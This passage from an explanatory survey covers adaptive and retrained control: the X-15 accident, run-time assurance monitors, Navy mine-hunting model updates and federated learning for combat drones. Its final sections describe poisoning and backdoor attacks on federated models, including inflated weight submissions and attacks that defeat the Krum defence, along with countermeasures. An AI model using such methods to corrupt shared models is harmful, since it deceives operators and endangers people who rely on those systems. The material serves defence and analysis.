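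At 10:33:05 he switched to a second stick that worked the rockets directly. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this, but evidence indicates that he forgot. His main attitude display was in a special mode for precise pointing, and his movements suggest that he read it as if it were in normal mode. Ground controllers had seen erratic data since the arcing began, but at 10:33:25 they told him he was in "real good shape". He reported a spin 36 seconds later.

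The aircraft turned three times and came out of the spin upside down, in a 45-degree dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died.

Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the crash the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The adaptive controller did not start the sequence. Nobody had required environmental tests of a probe before it was installed, because it was not considered critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues blame the accident on electrical arcing in the probe and think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.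 The original investigators had suggested that the pilot, Adams, was prone to spatial disorientation, a false sense of which way he was facing. The later analysis found no evidence that this affected him during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, similarly trace the loss of control to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and their effect on the pilot's decisions.

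Still, the MH-96 played a large part in the final seconds. Adams had recovered from the spin, and Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillating control surfaces. They think he would probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96. The system monitored its circuits for failures, but a gain changer can set a dangerous gain even when all its circuits are working.

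### What a modern adaptive law would change

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident with the MH-96 and then with their own controller. Their design starts with conventional gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight path, and an adaptive part adds a correction. Like the simple law, its update law multiplies the error by a measured signal, but it differs in two relevant ways.

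The controller is programmed with the limits of the control surfaces, so it calculates how much of the error comes from a surface reaching its limit and adapts only to the rest. In the earlier example, once the gain reaches 10, the computer commands 10 degrees of surface deflection, but the surface moves only 8. The missing 2 degrees account for the whole error of −2, so the gain stays at 10. The control law also pulls the adaptive parameters back once they exceed a preset size. The researchers can prove that the system is stable under stated assumptions, which nobody had done for the MH-96.

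They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft with the MH-96 drifted about 15 degrees off heading, as Adams's aircraft had, and then went out of control. With the new controller, it completed the flight despite the same fault, although its surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same three researchers, re-examines the accident using a controller of this kind, which combines a schedule of gains, a Lyapunov proof and an allowance for saturation.

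This is good evidence that the newer law copes better with a weak control surface, but weaker evidence about the accident. The 80% figure is an assumption, and electrical noise that upsets a gain changer is a different fault from a surface losing most of its effect. The simulated wing-rocking stayed within its limits and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams's wing-rocking was excessive and he did recover. The proof applies near the planned path, and a Mach 5 spin is far from it. A better control law would also not have corrected the display or made the ground controllers abort the flight. Dydek and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that a modern control system would have brought every one of the programme's roughly 200 flights home safely.

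### Simulated damage on an F-15

NASA returned to the problem with its Intelligent Flight Control System, which it tested on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. The aim was now to cope with damage to the aircraft rather than changes in the surrounding air. A conventional controller relies on a model of the aircraft that is wrong once part of the tail has jammed. NASA hoped that a neural network could learn in flight how the damaged aircraft differed from that model.

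In the second version of the system, the main controller used dynamic inversion. It solved approximate equations of motion backwards to find the control-surface movements that would produce the response the pilot wanted. After damage, these equations gave the wrong answer, and the aircraft no longer followed its reference model. The network changed its weights according to the remaining error and added a correction to the command. This was a small case of on-board learning, with no person approving each change.

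John Burken and colleagues at NASA first tested the network in a simulator, with a jammed control surface and with a fault that made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The aircraft followed its model more closely with the network than without it, and a command in one axis caused less unwanted motion in the others.

The results in flight were less clear. In trials that John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007, software froze one of the F-15's stabilators, which are moving tail surfaces, to imitate a failure. Pilots then tried to hold formation with another aircraft, with the adaptation on and off. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll, pilots tended to fall into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which their corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and make it worse. Pilots also adapt, and a change that reduces the computer's error can make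 the aircraft harder to fly.

NASA then tried simpler designs on a modified F/A-18. The simplest had one adaptive number for pitch and another for roll, with an update law much like the one at the start of this section. With fewer adaptive numbers, engineers have fewer interactions to analyse before a flight, but the system can correct fewer kinds of damage. An aircraft has little room for trial and error, unlike a legged robot that can fall, get up and try another gait.

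In the F-15 trials, crews flew short, planned manoeuvres with a simulated fault that they could remove. The trials provide evidence about control immediately after damage, but NASA did not use them to measure how much longer an aircraft could remain in service.

### Learned adaptation to wind

Neural-Fly, which Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at Caltech published in 2022, divided the learning between the ground and the air. Before flight, a neural network learned how a small drone's motion affects the force of the wind on it. During flight, the drone estimated that force as

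force ≈ φ(x) × a

where x is the drone's current motion, φ is the fixed network and a is a short list of coefficients. Only the coefficients changed in the air. The University of Pennsylvania's factorised models used a similar division.

The division works only if φ captures what all winds have in common. The researchers therefore trained it against a second network that predicted the wind condition from φ's output. Training penalised φ whenever the second network was right, which pushed information about particular winds out of φ and into the coefficients. The training used 12 minutes of flight data in total.

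In Caltech's wind tunnel, the drone followed a figure-of-eight in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, well above those in its training data. Caltech reported tracking errors between a quarter and two-fifths of those of leading adaptive controllers, a large improvement. But the test measured how well the drone held its path over minutes, so it gives little evidence of whether the same network would still suit the drone after a year of worn motors and replaced propellers.

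Later work extended the method to other changes. O'Connell and colleagues developed a controller for aircraft with more rotors than they need. It can detect a failed rotor from the aircraft's motion, without special sensors, and shift the load to the others. Another Caltech group put cameras and a large pretrained vision model on ground vehicles so that the controller could use the appearance of the terrain ahead as well as its past errors. In 2025 Sunbochen Tang, Haoyuan Sun and Navid Azizan at MIT had the software also select the form of its update law, and reported half the tracking error of their comparison methods in simulation.

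### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it and make it handle like other aircraft. It became the test aircraft for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, and in September 2023 an AI agent flew it in close-range practice combat against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

Several teams, including Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, supplied agents they had trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. The first flights, in December 2022, revealed some differences from the simulations. People on the ground dealt with these by changing the software and retraining the agents. The agents did not keep learning during combat, so the X-62A is an example of human-run retraining, although journalists often describe it as an aircraft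 that learns.

DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The line count does not measure hours of work, but it is hard to interpret as a reduction in reprogramming. The programme showed that engineers can change and recheck such software within days on an aircraft built for the purpose.

Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control at any time, but DARPA said they never had to during the practice fights. The agents had to follow the same training rules as human pilots, such as minimum distances between aircraft. In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat while an agent controlled the aircraft. The X-62A remains a research aircraft, and the Air Force has since planned upgrades that include a radar, which would let researchers test agents against opponents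 too far away to see.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance software automates what the safety pilots did by hand. The approach goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could use controllers they could not fully verify.

Take a learned controller that must not fly a drone into the ground:

1. A monitor reads the drone's height and speed of descent many times a second, independently of the learned controller.
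2. It calculates how much height the drone would lose if the fallback controller took over now. With a descent speed v, a delay T before the drone responds and an upward acceleration a, the loss is vT + v²/(2a).
3. The switching condition compares this with the actual height. If the height is no more than the predicted loss plus a safety margin, the monitor disconnects the learned controller.
4. The fallback controller levels the wings and pulls up. Once the drone is safely high again, the system may hand control back.

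If v is 100 metres per second, T is 1 second and a is 20 metres per second squared, the drone would lose 100 + 250 = 350 metres. With a margin of 50 metres, the monitor switches at 400 metres.

The guarantee is that the drone will not hit the ground, whatever the learned controller does, provided that the drone starts high enough, the sensors work, the monitor checks often enough and the fallback performs as calculated. Engineers can then retrain or replace the learned controller without proving this property again, which could greatly affect certification. F-16s have carried a similar system since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up if the pilot has not reacted in time. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. This is evidence from operational use, but the F-16 monitor protects against human error rather than the errors of a learning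 machine.

The guarantee covers only the hazard that the designers wrote into the switching condition. The drone in the example could still hit another aircraft or search the wrong valley while flying at a safe height. If the learned controller deteriorates, the fallback may take over so often that the drone stays safe but can't do its job. The number of takeovers per flying hour would be a simple sign of this decline, and operators could record it without labelled data.

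Some situations have no safe fallback. A driverless car can often stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a simple controller may be unable to recover it from a spin. According to NASA, an X-15 pilot without any automatic help had a low probability of surviving re-entry from high altitude, so a monitor that switched the MH-96 off at the first sign of trouble could have caused a crash. But during the final oscillation, switching it off was probably the right action. A monitor would have had to distinguish between these situations using instruments that had been unreliable for much of the flight.

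The monitor's model can also go out of date. Suppose ice or a damaged wing reduces the drone's upward acceleration from 20 to 12.5 metres per second squared. Pulling up now takes 100 + 400 = 500 metres, but the monitor still takes over only at 400, so the drone hits the ground even though every component of the safety system works as specified. Engineers can widen the margin, but that causes more needless takeovers. They can also have the monitor estimate the acceleration during flight, but then the monitor is adaptive too, and they have to verify its estimates as carefully as the controller it monitors.

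## The US Navy's mine-hunting drones

The US Navy has tried to make retraining routine for the underwater drones that search the seabed for mines. Its Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) began in 2022 and aims to cut each round of retraining from months to days. The drones do not learn under water, so people retrain them, just as engineers retrained the X-62A's agents on the ground after its first flights.

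A mine-hunting drone looks like a small torpedo. It swims in a grid while its side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to each side and turns the echoes into a picture of the seabed. On flat sand, a mine appears as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it, where the mine has blocked the sound. Automatic target recognition software searches the images for such shapes. Defence officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that sailors used to go through the images themselves to tell explosives from fish traps.

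### Why recognition goes stale

A model that works on flat sand may do badly elsewhere, because rocks and debris also produce bright echoes and shadows, and marine life adds clutter. Alex Campbell is the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. He told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, an early 2023 call for research proposals, the Navy's existing software suited uniform seabeds with little marine life. In busier coastal waters it could not reliably tell mines from clutter, so it raised more false alarms and made more work for its operators.

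Opponents also introduce new mines, and the Navy changes its sensors. When a company asked about future sensors, the Navy replied that they would probably change, but that it did not expect algorithms to work on datasets they had not been trained on. So even with a good first model, the Navy needs new training data whenever conditions change much.

Sediment gradually buries a mine, and weed and barnacles alter its outline. Conditions can also change suddenly when a ship carries the drones to another sea. Before AMMO, the Navy could not respond quickly to these changes. New recognition software had to wait for the vehicle's next hardware maintenance, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a post by Domino Data Lab, the project's main software contractor.

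### The retraining cycle

DIU called for proposals on 31 May 2022, according to Fiddler AI, one of the five companies it chose. The others were Domino, Arize AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. All five sell tools for tracking data and models and for deploying models. The developers of the recognition models include Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site.

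The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. A drone records sonar and camera images during a mission, and the crew collects them.
2. Monitoring software compares the new images with those the model trained on and alerts developers when they differ.
3. People label the new images, marking which objects are mines.
4. Developers train a new model on a wider range of conditions and threats.
5. They test it.
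6. Software prepares the model for the drone's computer and sends it when the drone surfaces, so nobody has to lift the drone out of the water.

Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the Navy office responsible for the drones, has said that returning vehicles needed new software "based on what they just learned". The vehicles brought back only recordings, so his remark is not evidence of on-board learning.

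Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* gives the most detail on monitoring. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings. The software plots the embeddings on a map. A cluster of new images far from the training images suggests a sensor fault or an unfamiliar seabed or object, and developers can look for the cause. This works without labels, but it measures how unfamiliar the images are, not whether the model gets them right. A model may do well on a new kind of sand, while a mine that an opponent has shaped like a fish trap could be plotted among the familiar images and raise no alert.

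Labels are harder to obtain. A sailor who examines a sonar image can correct many of the software's mistakes but may also misidentify an object, so confirming what it is may require sending down a camera or a diver.

Published accounts of AMMO give less detail about testing than about anything else. In its 2023 call for proposals, the Navy planned to check a prototype against "Government-provided target truth", meaning recordings in which the Navy already knew where the targets were. AMMO's developers may well use the same kind of test, but neither they nor the Navy has published a pass mark or a result.

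In the call for proposals, the Navy also asked for software closer to lifelong learning. It wanted algorithms that could learn in the field from operators' decisions about each object "without affecting prior performance", and thought developers might later install them on the vehicles. Operators would still supply the labels. The call was a request for research, so it shows only what the Navy wanted.

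### The published figures

The Navy ran the whole cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update a model fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* reports the same 97% reduction. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that deploying a model now took less than a week.

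Domino's figures look different because the company counts retraining, which produces the new model, separately from deployment, which puts it on the drones. The company has also changed its figures. *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, apparently an older summary of its work, gives two weeks for each step, while Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives six days.

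| Source | Step | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and DIU, in Defense Daily | Model update | 6 months | A few days | 97% |
| Ksiazek, in Bloomberg | Deployment | 6 months | Under a week | Over 96% |
| Domino, older summary | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |
| Domino, older summary | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Domino Data Lab, current page | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
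| Domino Data Lab, current page | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |

The official 97% figure matches Domino's six days for deployment, since 3% of six months is about five and a half days. The total time for the two steps is less clear. If one follows the other, a complete update used to take 18 months and now takes 12 days. But Domino's 2026 post describes a single six-day cycle, and Latent AI counts retraining within the original six months. The safest reading is that an update that took half a year or more now takes one or two weeks. The six months may also be a maximum, because Latent AI says "up to six months". In that case, the 97% figure comes from comparing the slowest old updates with a fast new one.

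Campbell also reported that the software had halved the time needed to search the ocean floor for mines, and that missions used 10 fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These savings come mainly from software doing the sailors' image review, and a model that never changed could have provided many of them. Faster retraining helps to preserve them when conditions change. Campbell did not give the original number of sailors or the hours that developers and labellers spend on each update. Their total hours could rise if updates become more frequent. For example, if each update took a tenth of the labour it used to but the Navy made 30 a year instead of two, the annual work would increase by half.

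### The 2026 contract and the Strait of Hormuz

DIU's first contracts with the five companies had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. In April 2025 Domino received $16.5 million to continue the work and, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), to extend it beyond mines. A year later the Navy awarded Domino a larger contract. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 May 2026 carried by Military Times, connects the contract with Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Reuters that with the company's software, the Navy could take drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic and prepare them for the strait in a week instead of a year. Reuters published the claim without comment from the Navy.

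The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026), lists a one-year contract for $16.6 million, with four one-year options that would bring the total to about $99.7 million by April 2031. It describes the work as machine learning for systems throughout the department and mentions neither mines nor Hormuz. The first year is worth almost exactly as much as the one-year 2025 contract reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DoD WHS inks $17M Software Licenses and Integration Services contract*. The optional years would average about $21 million each, and the Navy is not committed to them.

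The strait was a difficult place to use these drones. Fox News Digital reported in April, in *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz*, that the Navy had retired most of its dedicated minesweepers. Stephen N R (2026) describes the four-month operation that followed in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines*, citing the Financial Times. Robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, and divers or other robots then destroyed the suspected mines. Shipping executives and security advisers were confident that US forces had cleared the southern section near Oman, but less certain about the rest.

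Underwater drones were useful in the operation, but the account gives no evidence that retraining helped, since it mentions no model updates and does not connect the drones with AMMO. If Robinson's figures are right, an update that took a year would have arrived long after the clearance ended, so a fast update cycle could matter in this kind of operation.

Even complete mission records might not give the drones' detection rate, the share of mines present that they found, because the number present is uncertain. The International Maritime Organization put the number in the main shipping lanes at about 80, but analysts doubted some of Iran's claims, and the account cites only one confirmed sighting of a mine. Finding 60 mines would mean a detection rate of 75% if 80 were present, but 100% if there were only 60.

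The Navy can measure the rate properly by laying dummy mines in known positions. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) planned to do this in a competition for new mine-hunting systems in summer 2026. For finding mines on the seabed, DIU's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* lists a preferred classification probability of at least 60% and a preferred false-alarm probability of at most 40%. Among 1,000 objects that included 10 mines, a system that just met both preferences would identify 6 of the mines and, if the 40% applies to harmless objects, raise 396 false alarms. These targets were for other companies' systems and don't show how well AMMO's models perform. Public accounts of AMMO don't give either rate, before or after an update. Commodore Shaun Lieb, whose task force worked with the project, said his sailors could update the models while "remaining confident in their performance", but he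 gave no measurements.

The Navy ordered 82 more Lionfish drones in November 2026, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*, bringing the manufacturer's planned deliveries to 175. The manufacturer, HII, did not say where the Navy would use them. In September, Iranian media had claimed that Iran had captured a Remus 600, another HII drone. If the captured drone carried a recognition model, Iranian engineers might be able to find out which shapes the model misses, which would give the Navy another reason to replace the model quickly.

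### What a faster cycle is worth

HII says that more than 90% of the Remus vehicles it has delivered over the past 25 years are still in active service, so a vehicle can outlast many recognition models. Its operational lifespan depends on how quickly the Navy replaces those models.

An invented example shows how much the speed of retraining might matter. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 when new and falls by 0.02 a month, and the Navy requires at least 0.80. The model lasts (0.90 − 0.80)/0.02 = 5 months. If retraining begins when accuracy reaches 0.80 and takes R months, the drone is below standard for this share of the time:

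R / (5 + R)

Each model meets the standard for only five months, however long retraining takes. When retraining takes six months, the drone is below the standard for 6 of every 11 months, or 55% of the time, and accuracy has dropped to 0.68 by the time the new model arrives. When it takes a week, or 0.23 months, the drone is below the standard about 4% of the time.

The calculation assumes that accuracy falls steadily, that every new model starts at 0.90, that the drone keeps using the old model during retraining and that someone notices as soon as accuracy reaches 0.80. The last assumption matters most. If nobody notices for D months, the share of time the drone spends below standard becomes (D + R)/(5 + D + R). With a three-month delay, that share is 39% even if retraining takes only a week. Without better measurement, the Navy could therefore lose much of the benefit of buying faster retraining.

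Assuming that each new model starts at 0.90 overstates the slow process's performance. If conditions keep changing during retraining, a model trained on six-month-old data has already lost 0.12 when it reaches the drone, so it starts at 0.78 and never meets the standard. After a one-week cycle, a model starts at just over 0.895.

After a sudden change, such as Robinson's move from the Baltic to Hormuz, the drone could fall below standard on its first day in the new waters, rather than after five months, and remain below it until the update arrived.

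Accuracy is also a poor measure when mines are rare. If 10 of 1,000 objects were mines, a model that classified every object as harmless would be 99% accurate. A standard would need to set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and a model could reach one limit long before the other.

### Whether a frozen model is safer

Domino argues that leaving models unmonitored and unmaintained is dangerous, since commanders may act on unreliable intelligence from them. Domino sells the remedy, but its argument is sound within limits. Even if engineers have tested a model, the results apply only to the conditions of the test. If the seabed or the mines change, the risk of using the same software changes too, and a crew that trusts last year's score may declare a shipping lane clear when it isn't. The Navy had a similar concern before AMMO. Verdict (2024) reports that the Navy went to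 DIU in 2022 because its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt.

However, a new model is not necessarily better just because the old one has declined. Developers can quickly run the new model on stored recordings from familiar seabeds, which should show whether it can still recognise older mines. Testing it on a new type of mine is harder, because there may be only a few recordings, and any that developers use for training no longer provide an independent test. A sea trial with dummy mines would help, but it would be difficult to fit into a six-day cycle. DIU's competition scheduled nearly five weeks for trials in the water and another two for analysis, though a test of one model should be shorter because those trials covered complete systems from several companies.

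Remote updates also spread errors faster. A model that overlooks one kind of mine could reach every drone within days, and crews might not discover the mistake because they have little reason to revisit an object classified as harmless. False alarms are more likely to be discovered because someone usually checks them.

The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 could add to the pressure, because skipping a test would improve the strategy's main measure. According to Domino's 2026 post, that measure is "Mean Time to Effect", the time from raw sensor data to an operational result.

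When accuracy declines gradually, the Navy can make time for testing by starting to retrain earlier. In the invented example, adding three weeks of tests to a one-week cycle raises the time below standard from 4% to 16%. But if retraining starts when accuracy falls to 0.82 instead of 0.80, the Navy has a month to finish retraining and testing before the drone falls below the standard. The Navy would need about 1,500 labelled objects to tell 0.82 from 0.80 with a standard error of one percentage point.

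The Navy cannot start work on a new model early if the change is sudden and nobody has recordings from the new waters. It could then send the drones out to collect images and have sailors review them until the new model passes its tests. The reviews would temporarily take back some of the labour and time that Campbell said the software had saved.

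## Battlefield drones updated from combat data

In Ukraine, both armies keep changing their equipment and tactics to defeat each other's drones, so recognition software can go out of date much faster than software that detects mines, which do not react to the drones photographing them. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that the two sides launch thousands of drones at each other every day. Human pilots still fly most of them, but Ukraine already uses AI to guide some to their targets.

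### Jamming, disguise and retraining

Most small attack drones need a radio link to receive the pilot's commands and send back video. A jammer drowns out this link with noise, often during the final approach, because armies place jammers near likely targets. According to Fortune (2025), Russian jamming makes drones veer off course or fall from the sky. Shield AI's V-BAT surveillance drone passed Ukraine's jamming tests only after eight months of changes in 2024.

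Crews can switch frequencies or steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind it. They can also give the drone a small computer with an image-recognition model. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The gain may be smaller, since the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), in London, reported the same year that 20–40% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones reached their targets.

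Once a drone steers by sight, the appearance of its target matters more. In 2024 Russian crews began welding metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, and a model trained on ordinary tanks might not recognise a covered one. Both armies also set out inflatable and wooden decoys. New training images can help with sheds and decoys, but fixing a radio that cannot leave a jammed frequency requires new hardware.

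Engineers update a model using video recorded at pilots' stations. People label useful frames, developers retrain a model small enough for the drone's computer, and technicians load it onto the next batch of drones. Much of the technical work happens near the front, where Ukrainian brigades run workshops that rewire and reprogram drones before missions.

In December 2024, Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system, had gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews and was adding five or six terabytes a day. *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, will use 500,000 hours of this or similar footage to train AI for drones.

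Watching 500,000 hours of footage would take one person 250 years at 2,000 hours a year. At one image per second, the footage contains 1.8 billion images. If software picked out one in 100,000, people would have 18,000 to label, which would take 50 hours at ten seconds each. The choice of images therefore matters. Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the Swedish company Scaleout, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that his company's software looks for uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects and changed conditions. Like the Navy's monitoring software, it can miss the model's high-confidence mistakes.

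Published update times come mostly from companies and cover different kinds of work. Making the whole V-BAT aircraft resistant to jamming took eight months. Ultralytics (2026), which supplies Scaleout's image-recognition models, claims that Scaleout can produce a new detection model in hours instead of weeks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*, Hellander aims to release several new versions within a single day or operation. None of these figures is a measured update cycle for drones fighting in Ukraine.

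### Federated learning

Combat footage is often too secret and too large to share. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports on a way around this that combines artificial training images with federated learning. In federated learning, each vehicle, or a ground station that serves it, trains a copy of the same model on its own images and sends back only the changed weights. A central computer averages these weights and returns the new model to all the vehicles and stations.

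The usual method is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google developed for mobile phones. For each weight in the network, the computer calculates

new weight = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

where wₖ is the weight after participant k has trained, nₖ is the number of images it used and n is the total for all participants.

Suppose drones A and B have 100 images each and drone C has 800. A and B each supply 10% of the new model and C supplies 80%. If a weight starts at 0.50 and the drones change it to 0.52, 0.48 and 0.90 respectively, the new value is

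0.1 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82

All three drones then fly with a model that mostly reflects what C saw.

Sending model weights instead of footage saves radio traffic. Over a poor link of 100 kilobits per second, the model Scaleout uses most, at about 10.7 megabytes, would take about 14 minutes to send, while a hundred gigabytes of footage would take three months. An opponent who intercepts the weights might be able to reconstruct the images used to train the model. Scaleout's researchers tested this on commercial-grade vision models and report in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* that reconstruction often fails under realistic conditions.

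### Captured and deceived drones

Counting images gives C the most influence, even if its 800 images all show the same wooden tank from different angles. If people labelled them all as tanks, every drone in the fleet would become more likely to attack wooden tanks. An opponent could cause this without breaking into the system, by building a convincing decoy and leaving it where C would find it. Human labelling offers partial protection, but the decoy may also fool the labeller.

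An opponent who controls a participant can do more. Suppose the enemy captures A, which supplies only 10% of the model, and wants the shared weight to be 0.90. If the others leave it at 0.50, A can submit 4.50:

0.1 × 4.50 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.90

A could also claim to have trained on far more than 100 images. Encrypting the link would not stop either trick, because the false update comes from an authorised machine.

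In Scaleout's design, ground stations train the model, so a captured drone should not be able to submit weights. It would still give the enemy a copy of the model to test disguises against. A captured ground station would be much more dangerous if its passwords and keys were intact.

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They tried to make a shared image classifier label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds while otherwise working normally. Such a planted error is called a backdoor. An attacker who took part in a single round of training could immediately bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the attacker's task. In a separate word prediction test, an attacker who controlled eight of the 80,000 participants could make the backdoor work half the time. An attacker who only altered training data, without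 manipulating the weights, needed to control 400 participants for the same result.

A simple defence is to limit how far any participant can move a weight. With a limit of 0.05, C's 0.90 would count as 0.55 and the average would be 0.54 instead of 0.82. Another is to take the median of the three values, 0.52, which would be the same however high C's value was. Ziteng Sun and colleagues at Google found in 2019 that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise could weaken backdoor attacks without much loss of overall accuracy.

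More elaborate defences can fail against an attacker who knows about them. Krum, a defence that Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses only the one update closest to its neighbours. Minghong Fang and colleagues designed false updates that stayed close together so that Krum would select one. Controlling 20 of 100 participants, they raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit recognition model from 11% to 75%.

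Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that such experiments exaggerate the danger. They thought an attacker could realistically control no more than about 0.1% of participants in a commercial system with millions of phones, and defences that needed little computation worked well at that level. The argument is reasonable for phones but not for a brigade, where the enemy might control one of ten ground stations training a model together. That is 10% of the participants, a hundred times the share they considered realistic.

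These defences can also block useful updates, which is particularly awkward in war. Suppose C's 800 images are genuine and show a new kind of camouflage that A and B have not met. C's update will differ from theirs for a good reason, but a defence against outliers will suppress it, even though passing on C's experience is the main reason to connect the drones. A computer that receives only the weights may be unable to distinguish a valuable discovery from an attack, so someone may have to inspect C's images, which federated learning was meant to leave in place.

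Testing the combined model on labelled images would catch a general drop in accuracy. A backdoor is harder to catch because the model behaves normally until an image contains the attacker's chosen pattern, which the test images are unlikely to include. Scaleout sells software that simulates poisoned data and backdoors so that customers can practise finding them.

### The ALMA trial

Scaleout grew out of research at Uppsala University and originally worked on machine learning for trucks. NATO selected it for its DIANA innovation programme in February 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO*. In January 2026 its software flew in a Swedish trial of ALMA, a cheap loitering munition (a drone that searches an area before it attacks) led by BAE Systems Bofors.

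Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and required no communication. People had set the mission's parameters beforehand, including the type of vehicle to engage, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map that a person had drawn.

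Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives technical details of a trial at Karlskoga at −18 °C. Hellander mentions the same temperature when describing the public demonstration with BAE, so the two accounts may overlap, although Tom's Hardware treats the trial as a separate test. The drone estimated a target's distance from its apparent size in the image and its known real size. A single estimate was off by 0.5% to 5%, but averaging successive estimates reduced the error to one or two metres. When the drone lost sight of a target, it flew to the last known position and looked again.

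The trial tested searching, locating, ranking and pursuing, but not learning. Remembering where a vehicle was a few seconds ago does not change how the drone recognises vehicles, and Scaleout gives no indication that the model's weights changed in flight. The company describes retraining and federated learning in the same article, but as features of its wider platform.

Scaleout is less careful in its publicity, claiming on its home page that it enabled the drones in the BAE demonstration "to learn and operate" without central data links. Channel 24, a Ukrainian news site, went further and reported that the algorithms could train during a combat mission.

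Hellander contradicts this in his interview with TechRadar, saying that small drones usually run a fixed model in flight, while retraining and approval take place on the ground. A disconnected node keeps running its "last approved model" and stores its detections until the link returns. On the ground, a person labels the chosen images, the software adjusts the model and tests it against a benchmark, and an operator approves the result. The new model can first run in shadow mode, making predictions alongside the old one without controlling anything. Hellander warns that uncontrolled retraining during a mission would create "serious assurance problems".

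Under Scaleout's method, therefore, people retrain the models close to the front. This clearly helps oversight, because the commander of a disconnected drone knows which model it is using. It also means that a drone that loses contact for a week gets no better at recognising anything in that time.

Evidence for the ground-based part comes from other tests. Oracle, whose portable computers Scaleout used, describes a demonstration for NATO's programme in which local command centres combined model updates while cut off from central command. In June 2026 Scaleout reported a test with the Swedish Air Force that linked a station at an air base with another in an Uppsala laboratory. Testers degraded the laboratory's connection and then cut it. The laboratory station kept detecting objects and choosing images for people to label. When the connection returned, it sent its backlog, with urgent alerts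 near the front.

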